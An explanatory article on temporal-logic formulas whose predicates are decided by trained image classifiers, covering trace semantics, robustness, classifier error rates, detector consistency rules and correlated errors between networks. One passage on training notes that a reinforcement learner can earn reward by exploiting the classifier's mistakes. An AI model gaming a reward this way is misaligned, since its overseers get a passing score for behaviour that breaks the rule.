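# Temporal-logic specifications whose predicates are trained image classifiers

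## What it means to put a trained classifier inside a temporal-logic formula

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time. Engineers use it to write requirements that a computer can check, such as "every request eventually gets a reply" or "whenever a pedestrian is in view, the car is slow within one second". These requirements combine predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each time step ("a pedestrian is in view", "the car is slow"), with operators such as "always" and "eventually" that connect them across time. In conventional software, a predicate refers to a program variable or a sensor reading, and an engineer can define it in one line. But nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of the pixels in a camera image, so several research groups have used a trained neural network to decide whether such a predicate holds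 in each frame, then evaluated the formula on the network's outputs. The formula is as readable as before, but its result now depends on a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

### The stop-sign problem

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) considers a neural network that drives a car and has to slow it down whenever a stop sign appears in the front camera's view. Tools that prove properties of neural networks need each property written as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Some properties are easy to write this way, such as "no image within distance ε of this image receives a different class", which mentions only quantities the tool already has. The output constraint in the stop-sign rule ("decelerate") is also easy to write, but the input constraint would have to describe, in pixels, every position, shape, colour and angle of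 every stop sign. Xie and colleagues call this "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and argue that anyone who could write such a constraint could turn it into a detection algorithm and would not need machine learning.

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) had come to the same judgement about any task that mimics human perception, and advised specifying the whole system instead of the network. Their specification for an automatic emergency brake requires that, whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds a minimum Δ. This requirement is exact only if the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle are given. A simulator stores both, but on a real road the obstacle's position has to come from the sensors, usually through a network, so the perceptual problem returns in the distance term.

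A pixel-level definition would not necessarily make learning pointless, because a definition can be precise without giving a usable detector. Seshia and colleagues themselves treat an image x as the result of applying a rendering function R to a description s of the scene, so that R(s) = x. One could then define "x shows a stop sign" as "some scene containing a stop sign renders to x", which is precise but doesn't provide a practical way to detect stop signs. However, R would have to model everything that can stand in front of a camera, in all weathers and through every lens. The argument therefore holds as a claim about engineering practice, which is enough to motivate using a network.

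### Traces and temporal operators

A formula holds or fails on a trace, the sequence of states or camera frames, one per time step. Take a car whose front camera records 10 frames a second. A 60-second drive gives a trace of 600 frames, numbered 0 to 599. The rule for this car is

G(ped implies F[0,10] slow)

where "ped" stands for "a pedestrian is in view" and "slow" for "the wheel speed is below a fixed limit", say 20 km/h. At every frame, if a pedestrian is in view, the car must be slow at that frame or at one of the next ten, which is to say within one second.

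*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines the exact meanings of the standard operators on a finite trace. The table adds the bounded version needed for the car.

| Formula | Name | Holds at frame i when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | frame i + 1 exists and p holds there |
| p U q | until | q holds at some frame k, with k ≥ i, and p holds at every frame from i to k − 1 |
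| F p | eventually | p holds at frame i or at some later frame |
| G p | always | p holds at frame i and at every later frame |
| F[a,b] p | eventually, within bounds | p holds at some frame from i + a to i + b |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at frame 0. Only "next" and "until" are basic temporal operators. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates "not F not p". An implication fails only where its left side is true and its right side is false, so the car's rule requires nothing at frames without a pedestrian. The two arguments of "until" are easy to swap, and De Giacomo and Vardi do so in their informal gloss, though their formal clause is correct.

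A rule about future steps can fail because the trace ends. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give the example of a delivery robot that must charge at the next step whenever its battery is low, G(low implies X charge). If the battery is low at the last step, the robot has broken the rule, because "next" requires a further step and there is none. Some logics also offer a "weak next", which is true at the end of a trace. *LeanLTL* (2025), a treatment of these logics in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes it from the "strong next" in the robot's rule. The same problem affects the car's rule at frames 590 to 599, which have fewer than ten successors. Under the strict reading, if a pedestrian appears at frame 597, the car must be slow by frame 599.

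Some formulas are also weaker on finite traces. On an infinite trace, "always eventually p" requires p to recur forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it only requires p to hold at the last step. The car's rule would have a related weakness if it had no deadline. With F in place of F[0,10], a driver could pass fifty pedestrians at full speed, brake at frame 599 and satisfy the rule. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022) give another reason for deadlines in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. A requirement that something good happens "eventually" can stay unfulfilled forever with no identifiable moment of violation. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

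Researchers disagree about whether a recording that stops at frame 599 should count as a complete trace. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that it should not if the system is still running, because only the observation has ended. They favour a logic with three answers: "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. For the car's rule, the answer becomes "false" once a frame with a pedestrian and the next ten frames have passed without the car being slow in any of them. It can never become "true", because the car may always fail to slow for a later pedestrian. A program that checks the rule live can therefore report either a violation or that none is certain yet. Two truth values are enough for analysing a finished drive, and the 600 frames count here as a complete trace.

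A yes-or-no answer about speed discards how far the speed is above or below the limit. Signal temporal logic, from Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), extends the approach to real-valued signals. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković use it to require, for example, that after a trigger the size of a signal drops below 1 within 600 time units and stays there for at least 300. The logic is usually paired with robustness, a real number that measures by how much a trace satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) computes robustness in the standard way. Each predicate has a numerical margin, which for "slow" is the limit minus the current speed. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger;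 "always" takes the smallest margin in its time window and "eventually" the largest. If the car's lowest speed in the second after a pedestrian appears is 17 km/h, then F[0,10] slow has a robustness of 3 km/h at that frame.

### From camera image to truth value

The operators work on truth values or margins, regardless of how these are computed. Some mapping has to compute them from the state of the world. In Maler and Ničković's 2004 logic, this is a "static mapping from continuous domains into propositions", which the engineer writes by hand. For "slow", the mapping only checks whether the measured wheel speed is below 20 km/h.

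Evaluating "ped" takes several steps instead of that single comparison. At frame i, a pedestrian is either present or absent, and the camera captures the scene as an image. A network maps the image to a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts the score to a truth value. For example, "ped" might be true at frame i when the score is at least 0.5. The temporal operators then use only the resulting 600 truth values, not the images, and treat them just as they would hand-written ones.

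Suppose the network gives four successive frames the scores 0.12, 0.47, 0.81 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, "ped" becomes true at the third frame. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes it true at the second, so the car's one second to slow down starts a tenth of a second earlier. Changing the threshold therefore changes the requirement, even though the formula stays the same.

Xie and colleagues, whose assertion language first made it possible to prove properties like the stop-sign rule, call the added network a specification network. It is separate from the network they want to check. Suppose a network g recognises stop signs and a network f drives the car. The rule is then that if g(x) is "yes", f(x) is "decelerate". This rule covers a single image x, and putting "always" in front of it extends it to a whole drive.

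Hoxha and colleagues instead have their network estimate the margins, including distance and clearance, directly from the images, and a fixed calculation then turns the estimates into the robustness of the formula. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, object to building a separate classifier for each predicate, because every new predicate may need another module, and each module adds its own brittleness and calibration errors. They use a pretrained network that turns any image into a vector, and count a predicate as true when the current image's vector is close enough to that of a reference image. In one example, the rule is that a robot's gripper never holds the object. Over four frames, the distances to the reference images of an ungrasped object are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, against a threshold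 of 0.409. The first three frames pass with shrinking margins and the fourth, in which the gripper has closed on the object, fails by about 0.02, so the robustness of "always not grasped" is about −0.02. This method avoids training a classifier for each predicate, but it still depends on a trained network and a threshold. The 0.02 is also measured in distance between vectors, which has no fixed equivalent in centimetres.

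### True verdict and perceived verdict

A learned predicate is one whose truth value a trained network decides. A formula that contains one has two verdicts on the same drive. The perceived verdict is the formula's truth value given the network's outputs, and the true verdict is the value it would have if every predicate were decided correctly. Suppose the road is empty, the car is doing 50 km/h, and the network mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian at frame 200. The car has no reason to brake and is not slow at any frame from 200 to 210, so the perceived verdict is "violated" and the true one is "satisfied". If instead a child steps into view, the driver carries on at full speed, and the network misses the child in every frame, the perceived verdict is "satisfied" and the true one is "violated".

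Bensalem and colleagues use separate predicates for the actual state of the world and for what the detector reports. For an automated parking system, they require that for every object y in the world, if y is a pedestrian within X metres, the detector reports some object z as a pedestrian at nearly the same position. The predicates "pedestrian(y)" and "range(y)" refer to ground truth, while "ODC_pedestrian(z)" refers to the output of the object detection component and may be wrong. A requirement that uses both kinds of predicate is a requirement on the detector, and a tester can check it wherever ground truth is available, in a simulator or on labelled recordings. For the road, where ground truth is not available, Bensalem and colleagues write rules in terms of perception alone, for instance about a red light that the system has "sensed". A car can evaluate such a rule on itself at any moment,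 but it still satisfies the rule if it fails to detect a red light and drives through it.

Another example concerns a stop sign that the network has identified with a score of at least 0.9. Once more than 0.3 seconds have passed since such an identification, the formula forbids the car from moving unless it has stopped in the meantime. The English sentence printed beside it instead forbids the car from moving when an identification has occurred within the last 0.3 seconds, which would leave no time to react. Such slips are unrelated to neural networks, but they mean that the true verdict, which is the correct evaluation of the formula as written, may differ from what the formula's author intended.

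Kapoor and colleagues use the distinction to define correctness. Their ground-truth monitor evaluates the rule on the actual states, and a perception-based monitor is semantically correct if it gives the same answer on every prefix of every execution. No experiment can establish this, so they measure how often the two monitors agree on test data. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies a more general version of the problem in logic. It considers monitors that receive a trace with steps lost, repeated, reordered or replaced by others, and examines the properties for which their answers remain trustworthy. A classifier error is a mild form of replacement, since it changes the value of one predicate and leaves the rest of the step intact.

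All of this assumes that each image has a correct label. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make the assumption explicit in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They posit a ground-truth function f that assigns the right label to every input, and define a network's error as the probability that its output differs from f's on an input it meets in operation. They also point out that part of this error can be irreducible, because two people may label the same image differently. If a figure is half hidden behind a van at dusk, "ped" may have no settled truth value, in which case the drive has no settled true verdict either.

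The wording of a predicate also affects whether a classifier can evaluate it correctly. "A pedestrian is in view" is a statement about the image, so a pedestrian completely hidden by a van does not make it true. "A pedestrian is within 20 metres" is a statement about the world, and a hidden pedestrian can make it true. Even the best possible image classifier would get this second predicate wrong when the van hides the pedestrian.

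### How often the classifier is wrong

The usual summary of a classifier's mistakes is the confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier reports each class for each true class. For a yes-or-no predicate, the table has four cells, which give four common measures. The false positive rate is the share of frames without a pedestrian in which the classifier reports one. The false negative rate is the share of frames with a pedestrian in which it reports none. Recall is the share of frames with a pedestrian in which it reports one, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are correct.

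The car's network has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%. Its wheel sensor gives "slow" without error, so every difference between the two verdicts comes from errors in "ped". If 60 of the 600 frames contain a pedestrian, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Network reports a pedestrian | Network reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in view (60 frames) | 57 | 3 |
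| No pedestrian in view (540 frames) | 5.4 | 534.6 |

Recall is 95%, and precision is 57 out of 62.4, or about 91%. On a quieter road with pedestrians in only 6 frames, the same network would detect 5.7 of them on average and produce 5.9 false reports, so its precision would fall to about 49%. Precision depends on how common pedestrians are, so precision measured on a busy road does not apply to a quiet one. The two error rates transfer better, provided that the images are of a similar kind.

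For rare events, overall agreement is less informative than precision or recall. In a simulated driving task, Kapoor and colleagues found that their predicate for "the car has reached the goal" matched ground truth on 98.6% of frames, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83. These figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about one frame in twenty, so the predicate could miss about a sixth of those frames and still be right on nearly all frames. Errors on single frames do not always change the verdict on a whole episode, however. For a rule that required the car to reach one goal and later another, the verdict was correct for every episode.

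The two rates also don't show how errors group in time. Three missed frames out of 60 could be three isolated misses or a continuous third of a second in which the network fails to detect someone, and the difference matters for a rule with a one-second deadline. Bensalem and colleagues write a temporal formula that requires a detector to miss an object at most once in X frames, meaning that whenever a frame is wrong, the X − 1 frames before it were all correct.

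### What people do with such a formula

The most direct use is monitoring, in which a program evaluates the formula while the system runs and raises an alarm if the formula is violated. The monitor has access only to the perceived verdict. Hoxha and colleagues tested such monitors on a simulated crossroad with pedestrians and on real driving data from Waymo, the robotaxi company. The same program can also run on recordings afterwards. This gives results later, but it lets an engineer inspect the frames behind a verdict or use another sensor to determine whether the verdict was correct. Kapoor and colleagues did this with recordings of robot manipulation, using the gripper's readings as ground truth, and their formulas recovered the correct order of the phases in four of five episodes.

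A formula can also serve as a query. Someone with a thousand hours of dashcam footage might search for every stretch in which a pedestrian is in view and the car is still not slow a second later. An error then means an irrelevant clip or a missing one. This usually matters little, although missing clips may be a serious problem for a researcher who collects rare accidents this way.

Xie and colleagues want to prove that the stop-sign rule holds for all images that meet the stated conditions, including images no camera has yet recorded. The specification network becomes part of the theorem, which guarantees that the car decelerates whenever that network detects a stop sign.

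Finally, in training, the formula is the goal of a learning system. Seshia and colleagues note a large body of work that uses temporal logic to state objectives for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Robustness is a convenient reward because it measures partial progress. A learned predicate is more vulnerable here than in any other use, because the learner constantly searches for behaviour that scores well, and behaviour that exploits the classifier's mistakes scores as highly as behaviour that obeys the rule.

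## Choosing the network that supplies the predicate

### Predicates that need no network

Every learned predicate adds a source of error to the verdict, so it makes sense to use one only when nothing simpler can supply the truth value. In the car's rule, the wheel sensor already supplies "slow", and only "ped" needs the camera. Rewording the rule can sometimes remove that need. Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify the whole system leads to a rule about the distance to any obstacle. A radar can measure this distance without distinguishing a pedestrian from a post. But this changes the requirement, because the car now also has to slow down for parked vans and bins near the kerb.

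In a simulator, a program can read most predicates directly. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, wrote ten temporal rules for robot arms that do kitchen and tabletop tasks. One rule says that a robot must hold an object stably from the moment it grasps the object until it releases it:

G(grasped implies (stable U released))

At each time step, their program reads contacts, object positions and the state of the gripper from the simulator, and determines whether an object is "stable" partly from how it moves relative to the gripper. A database of 262 kinds of object and kitchen fixture lists properties such as "raw" and "fragile", so a rule about raw meat does not depend on recognising meat in an image. On the more complex of their two benchmarks, robot-control models broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of runs, including some runs that completed the task. If a classifier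 had supplied the predicates, part of that figure would have been recognition error, and measuring that part would have required the simulator's record.

A physical robot has no such record. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing it with force and contact sensors for collisions and grasps, position tracking for containment, and object recognition for properties such as "raw". They warn that these estimates are noisy and can fail, so anyone deploying such a monitor has to measure how much less reliable it becomes. Some predicates in a single set of rules therefore need a trained classifier, while others need only an ordinary sensor.

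### Four kinds of learned predicate

When a predicate does depend on recognising something in an image, there are four main kinds of network to choose from.

| Method | Input | Output | Cost of a new concept | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for one concept | An image | A score | Labelled images and a training run | High scores on images unlike the training data |
| Object detector | An image | A list of objects, each with a class, a score and a box | None if the class is on its list, otherwise labelled boxes and retraining | Missed, phantom or relabelled objects |
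| Vision-language model | One or more frames and a sentence | The probability of the answer "True" | A new sentence | Scores that do not match the rate of correct answers |
| Distance to reference images | An image and stored examples | A distance | A few example images and a threshold | Distances that reflect lighting or background |

The specification network in the stop-sign rule classifies one concept. Its developer needs labelled images with and without stop signs, and can then measure its confusion matrix for the predicate in the formula. Xie and colleagues also suggest that companies could share such networks in public repositories, or that regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish reference versions. Shared networks would spare each developer the training work and give different manufacturers' cars the same definition of a stop sign.

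A classifier returns a score for any image, even one unlike its training images. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned about 4,000 of the pictures a probability between 0.95 and 1 of being some particular digit. Raising the threshold on "ped" therefore gives little protection against unfamiliar scenes. Cheng and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This makes the probabilities less extreme. With a constant of 3, rejecting any answer below 0.6 removed a large part of the clothing and left the digits mostly unaffected.

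An object detector returns a list of objects instead of one score. The predicate "ped" then becomes "some object in this frame has the class pedestrian and a score of at least 0.5". The list also allows rules about individual objects. With a single score per frame, a formula cannot distinguish one pedestrian who stays in view from two who pass through one after the other. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds the quantifiers "for every object" and "for some object". It also stores the frame in which an object was picked, so a later part of the formula can look up the same object.

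Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give a rule about cyclists as an example. If the detector reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in each of the next five frames. With x and y as frame numbers and id as the object's identifier, the formula is

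G(for every id in frame x: (class(x, id) = cyclist and prob(x, id) > 0.7) implies, for every frame y from x to x + 5, (class(y, id) = cyclist and prob(y, id) > 0.6))

Fainekos and colleagues checked the rule on the output of the SqueezeDet detector for KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The rule failed because the detector reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. They then relaxed it to allow a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's original position, and the recording passed. Arizona State University's patent on TQTL, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, gives the full relaxed formula, which also requires the pedestrian's probability to exceed 0.6 and uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

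*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) prints SqueezeDet's output for another six KITTI frames, a fifth of a second of video. In most of them the detector draws a wide box around a cyclist, and often a narrower "pedestrian" box inside it. The two boxes may mark the same person. Both versions of the rule give the following results on these numbers.

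| Frame | Wide box | Narrow box | Original rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist, 0.75 | pedestrian, 0.63 | holds | holds |
| 1 | cyclist, 0.57 | none | fails | fails |
| 2 | pedestrian, 0.65 | none | fails | holds, 37 pixels away |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.59 | pedestrian, 0.72 | fails | holds, 18 pixels away |
| 4 | none | pedestrian, 0.80 | fails | holds, 23 pixels away |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.62 | pedestrian, 0.68 | holds | holds |

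The score of 0.75 in frame 0 triggers the rule, and a single failure in the next five frames violates it. The original rule fails in four of those frames. The relaxed rule fails only in frame 1, where it misses by 0.03 and the detector's label is correct. It holds in frame 2, where the label is wrong.

Both versions work only if the identifier refers to the same object throughout. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand, but note that some objects are not tracked correctly, such as in frame 4, where the cyclist's identifier belongs to the narrow box. Without a reliable tracker, they suggest looking for an object of the same class whose box overlaps the old one. This makes the formula longer and works only if the camera records enough frames per second.

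Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), developed by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, extends TQTL with regions of space. Its formulas can require, for example, that the box around a car overlap its own earlier position for at least three frames, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one point measured by the lidar, a laser scanner. This added expressiveness makes checking slower. No efficient method is known for arbitrary STPL formulas, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted set that a program can check in polynomial time. STPL formulas can still refer only to the classes that the detector recognizes. In the paper's examples, SqueezeDet has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), so a rule about traffic police or a cyclist's hand signal would need a new detector.

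A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, removes this limit. Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, use one to check whether an AI-generated video follows its prompt. Their predicates include "cyclist signals turn" and "cyclist avoids obstacle", which are not on any standard detector's list. For each predicate and each short group of frames, the model answers "True" or "False". Their program converts the model's raw scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) to probabilities and uses the probability of the answer as the predicate's score, multiplying the token probabilities if the answer has several tokens. A calibration step with a false-positive threshold then adjusts the score. Some video search systems score predicates similarly.

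Anyone who copies this method should use the probability of "True" as the score, even when the model answers "False", because otherwise a confident "False" would produce a high score. The wording also matters. "A pedestrian is in view" and "there is a person in the road" are different predicates, and a model may treat a cyclist pushing a bicycle differently under each. Running the model also takes a lot of computation, since checking five predicates on every frame of a 60-second drive requires 3,000 questions, although grouping frames reduces the number.

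Short questions of this kind are comparatively easy for current models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 12 open vision-language models and reached 97.3% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in VQAv2, a standard test with questions about photographs, compared with about 81% on the other types. An error rate of 2.7% would still mean about 16 errors in the car's 600 frames, and a single model would probably do worse than the combination. Sharan and colleagues object that using one neural network to evaluate another's video is "neither *rigorous* nor *interpretable*". Their formulas make the reasoning about time rigorous, but their method still uses a neural network to evaluate each predicate.

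The fourth method compares the current image with stored examples, as Kapoor and colleagues do in their work on robot grippers. Adding a concept takes a few pictures instead of a training set, which suits a robot that works in one place with one camera. On a road, a picture of a pedestrian at noon may be closer to a picture of an empty street at noon than to one of a pedestrian at dusk. The method is therefore a poor fit for "ped". A detector is the natural first choice for that predicate because pedestrians are among its standard classes.

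### Consistency and correctness

The cyclist rule is a consistency formula, which compares a network's outputs with each other, whereas a correctness formula compares them with ground truth. The two kinds of formula need different data, and a pass means something different for each.

Cheng and colleagues list four indirect ways to detect perception errors when a car is on the road and ground truth is not available: comparing the network's output with another sensor's, with domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, with the network's own output at other times, or with what normally happens inside the network. Consistency formulas mostly combine earlier and later outputs with some domain knowledge, such as the fact that a car does not vanish for a single frame.

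Consistency formulas need no labels, so they can run on any amount of raw video. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used TQTL to compare two popular detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, most violations came from objects that a detector had missed or misclassified. One detector mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian, apparently because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. Phantom objects were also common and could make a car brake unnecessarily.

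A violation is evidence of an error only if the rule forbids something that cannot happen. A cyclist cannot become a pedestrian in a twenty-fifth of a second, so if the label changes between two frames and the identifier is right, at least one label is wrong, although we cannot tell which from the formula. A drop in score is weaker evidence. In frame 1 of the table, the cyclist's score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, but the label remained correct. This violation shows that the detector is unstable, which may matter to the software that uses its output, but not that it was wrong.

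A pass proves even less, because a detector that calls every cyclist a pedestrian in every frame satisfies the cyclist rule. So does a detector that reports nothing, since the left side of the implication is then never true. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for many of their rules that the detector always detects objects. Consistency formulas are therefore good at finding flicker but bad at finding steady errors. Flicker can be serious. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that in the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian, several sensors detected the pedestrian but the software never gave the pedestrian a stable class. One of their rules requires each new object to receive a class within a second and keep that class until the object disappears.

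To find steady errors, an engineer has to add ground truth to the trace. A formula can then limit how far, how often and in what conditions the detector may deviate from it. For example, Bensalem and colleagues' rule requires the detector to report every nearby pedestrian. Human labels used as ground truth need checking too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found mismatches when they ran one of their consistency rules on KITTI's own labels as if a detector had produced them.

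The stop-sign rule is meant as a correctness formula, but it uses a specification network in place of ground truth. The rule can therefore reveal a mistake by the driving network only where the specification network does not make the same mistake.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a sticker covers part of a stop sign, and neither the driving network nor the specification network recognises the sign. The car drives through the junction, but the stop-sign rule still holds because it requires nothing when the specification network detects no sign. If only the driving network had missed the sign, the rule would have failed and revealed the problem. To avoid such systematic errors, Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train the specification network on a different dataset from the network it checks. They also recommend using a different architecture and different training settings.

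The benefit depends on how strongly the two networks' errors correlate. Suppose that each network misses a proportion p of stop signs, and let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that both networks miss exactly the same signs. The proportion that both miss is

p² + r · p(1 − p)

If p = 5% and the networks' errors are independent, both networks miss the same 0.25% of signs, and the rule catches 95% of the driving network's misses. One can estimate how correlation changes this figure by borrowing values that Bugaud measured between vision-language models on VQAv2. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. A family is a series, such as Qwen2.5-VL, whose members share architecture, training data and methods.

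| Correlation between misses | Signs that both networks miss | Driving network's misses that the rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.53 | 2.8% | 45% |
| 0.67 | 3.4% | 31% |

The table is only an illustration, because errors on stop signs will have their own correlations and the models in Bugaud's study had error rates above 5%. It suggests that choosing a network from another family helps, but much less than one might hope. Adding more networks also brings limited gains, because their errors are correlated. Bugaud calculated that the 17 models in the study were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

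On 1.1% of the VQAv2 questions, none of the 17 models gave a correct answer. Given the models' individual accuracies, independent errors would produce this result on about two questions in a trillion. Some of these questions may have disputable answers, but on the rest, any two models chosen as the driving network and the specification network would both be wrong, and if the question were yes-or-no, they would give the same wrong answer. On another 2.5% of questions, the best single model was right and the majority was wrong. If a majority vote of such models supplied the predicate, a system that had behaved correctly could be judged to violate the formula.

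*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found correlated errors. Every correlation between image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was positive. The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models have more strongly correlated errors, and that models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more often when both are wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer therefore cannot establish from the documentation alone that two models are independent.

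These results suggest that using a different architecture gives weak protection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity. It is harder to say whether different training data would work better, because models of one family usually share both data and architecture, and Bugaud's figures do not separate the two. Xie and colleagues prioritize different data over different architecture, which is plausible, but this evidence does not test it. Their order may also be difficult to follow if most developers start from the same public datasets. A shared reference network has a similar weakness, because once developers use it to label their training images, their own networks inherit its mistakes.

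Some blind spots come from the image rather than the network. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested a group of YOLO and DETR detectors in simulated bad conditions. In one scene with rain and a partly hidden object, their average confidence stayed near zero until the car was 11 to 12 metres away, a distance it would cover in less than a second at 50 km/h. If the rain and the obstruction removed the evidence from the image, a different architecture or different training data can't recover it.

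A different kind of sensor can help in such cases, as when a radar still measures distance while low sun blinds the camera. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar detectors object by object to find which object attributes are associated with disagreement between them. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not be enough when degradations are correlated across sensors or arise before the software combines their data, such as frozen or late frames.

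Human labels are another comparatively independent check, at least for recorded drives. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that on distorted images, one person's mistakes predict another person's better than they predict almost any model's. A human annotator is therefore likely to notice errors that a second network would repeat. The finding also implies that a second annotator adds less than a fully independent check would, because people make similar mistakes.

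An engineer with labelled images can measure the overlap directly. Suppose two networks each miss 50 of 1,000 stop signs. If their errors are unrelated, they should share two or three misses, and at a correlation of 0.53 they would share about 28. The images have to include rain, dusk and partly hidden signs in realistic proportions, because two networks that do well on clear photographs may still fail together in the conditions the specification was written for.

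## Writing the formula and choosing how it is evaluated

### Testing a formula on short traces

Once an engineer has a network for each learned predicate, they still have to write the formula and choose the rule that combines the networks' scores over time into one result. A formula often differs in meaning from its English description, and the quickest way to check is to evaluate it by hand on a trace of a few frames.

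Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *RT-NeuS*, answer questions about long videos by first using a temporal formula to find the relevant part. For a question about what a man does with some tree branches once he has found and debarked them, they give the formula

(F finds and F debarks) U uses

Suppose the man finds the branches at frame 10, debarks them at frame 20 and uses them at frame 30. The left side of "until" has to hold at every frame before 30. But at frame 11 the finding is over and does not happen again, so "F finds" is false and the formula fails on exactly the story in the question. It does hold for any video in which the man is already using branches at frame 0, because "until" is satisfied at once when its right side is true. A formula that captures the intended order is

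F(finds and F(debarks and F uses))

The same property of "until" affects an example from Choi, Goel and colleagues' *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (2024). They want scenes in which a school-zone sign and children are visible until the car leaves the zone, and write (sign and children) U (not sign). An hour of motorway footage satisfies this formula, since there is no sign at frame 0. Requiring "sign and children" at the first frame excludes the motorway. But "not sign" still doesn't show that the car has left the zone, because a sign leaves the camera's view as soon as the car passes it, long before the zone ends.

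Choi and colleagues also describe "a until b" as requiring b to stay true at every later step, and Sharan and colleagues repeat this description. Under the standard definition, which *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) follows, b only has to hold once. The two readings give different answers for a drive past two school zones. Both groups evaluate their formulas with the program Storm, which implements the standard definition, so a user who relied on their description could get unexpected results.

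In most of these systems a language model translates the user's sentence into logic, and the formula may run without anyone having read it. In *FVScore* (Long, Le and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked the requirements that a model had extracted from prompts for AI-generated videos and found 96% to 97% of them faithful to the prompt. But each of those requirements has only one temporal operator. Nested formulas, like the one about the branches, leave more room for error, so it is still worth testing them on one trace that should pass and one that should fail.

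### Four results from the same scores

Suppose a network assigns p scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 in three successive frames, and the formula is G p. Published systems combine such scores in four ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Is every score at least 0.5? | true | Does the network report p in every frame at this threshold? |
| Minimum margin | Smallest of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.45 | 0.3 | How far could the threshold rise before the answer changed? |
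| Satisfaction probability | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.684 | How likely is it that p is true in all three frames? |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.883 | In what share of the frames should we expect p to be true? |

The first two rules describe the network's output, but not how likely the network is to be wrong. The other two do reflect this if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that p is true in 80% of the frames with a score of 0.8. The figure of 0.684 also requires the frames to be independent given their scores, so knowing whether p is true in one frame must not help predict whether it is true in the next. The average doesn't need this assumption, because expected values add whether or not the frames are independent.

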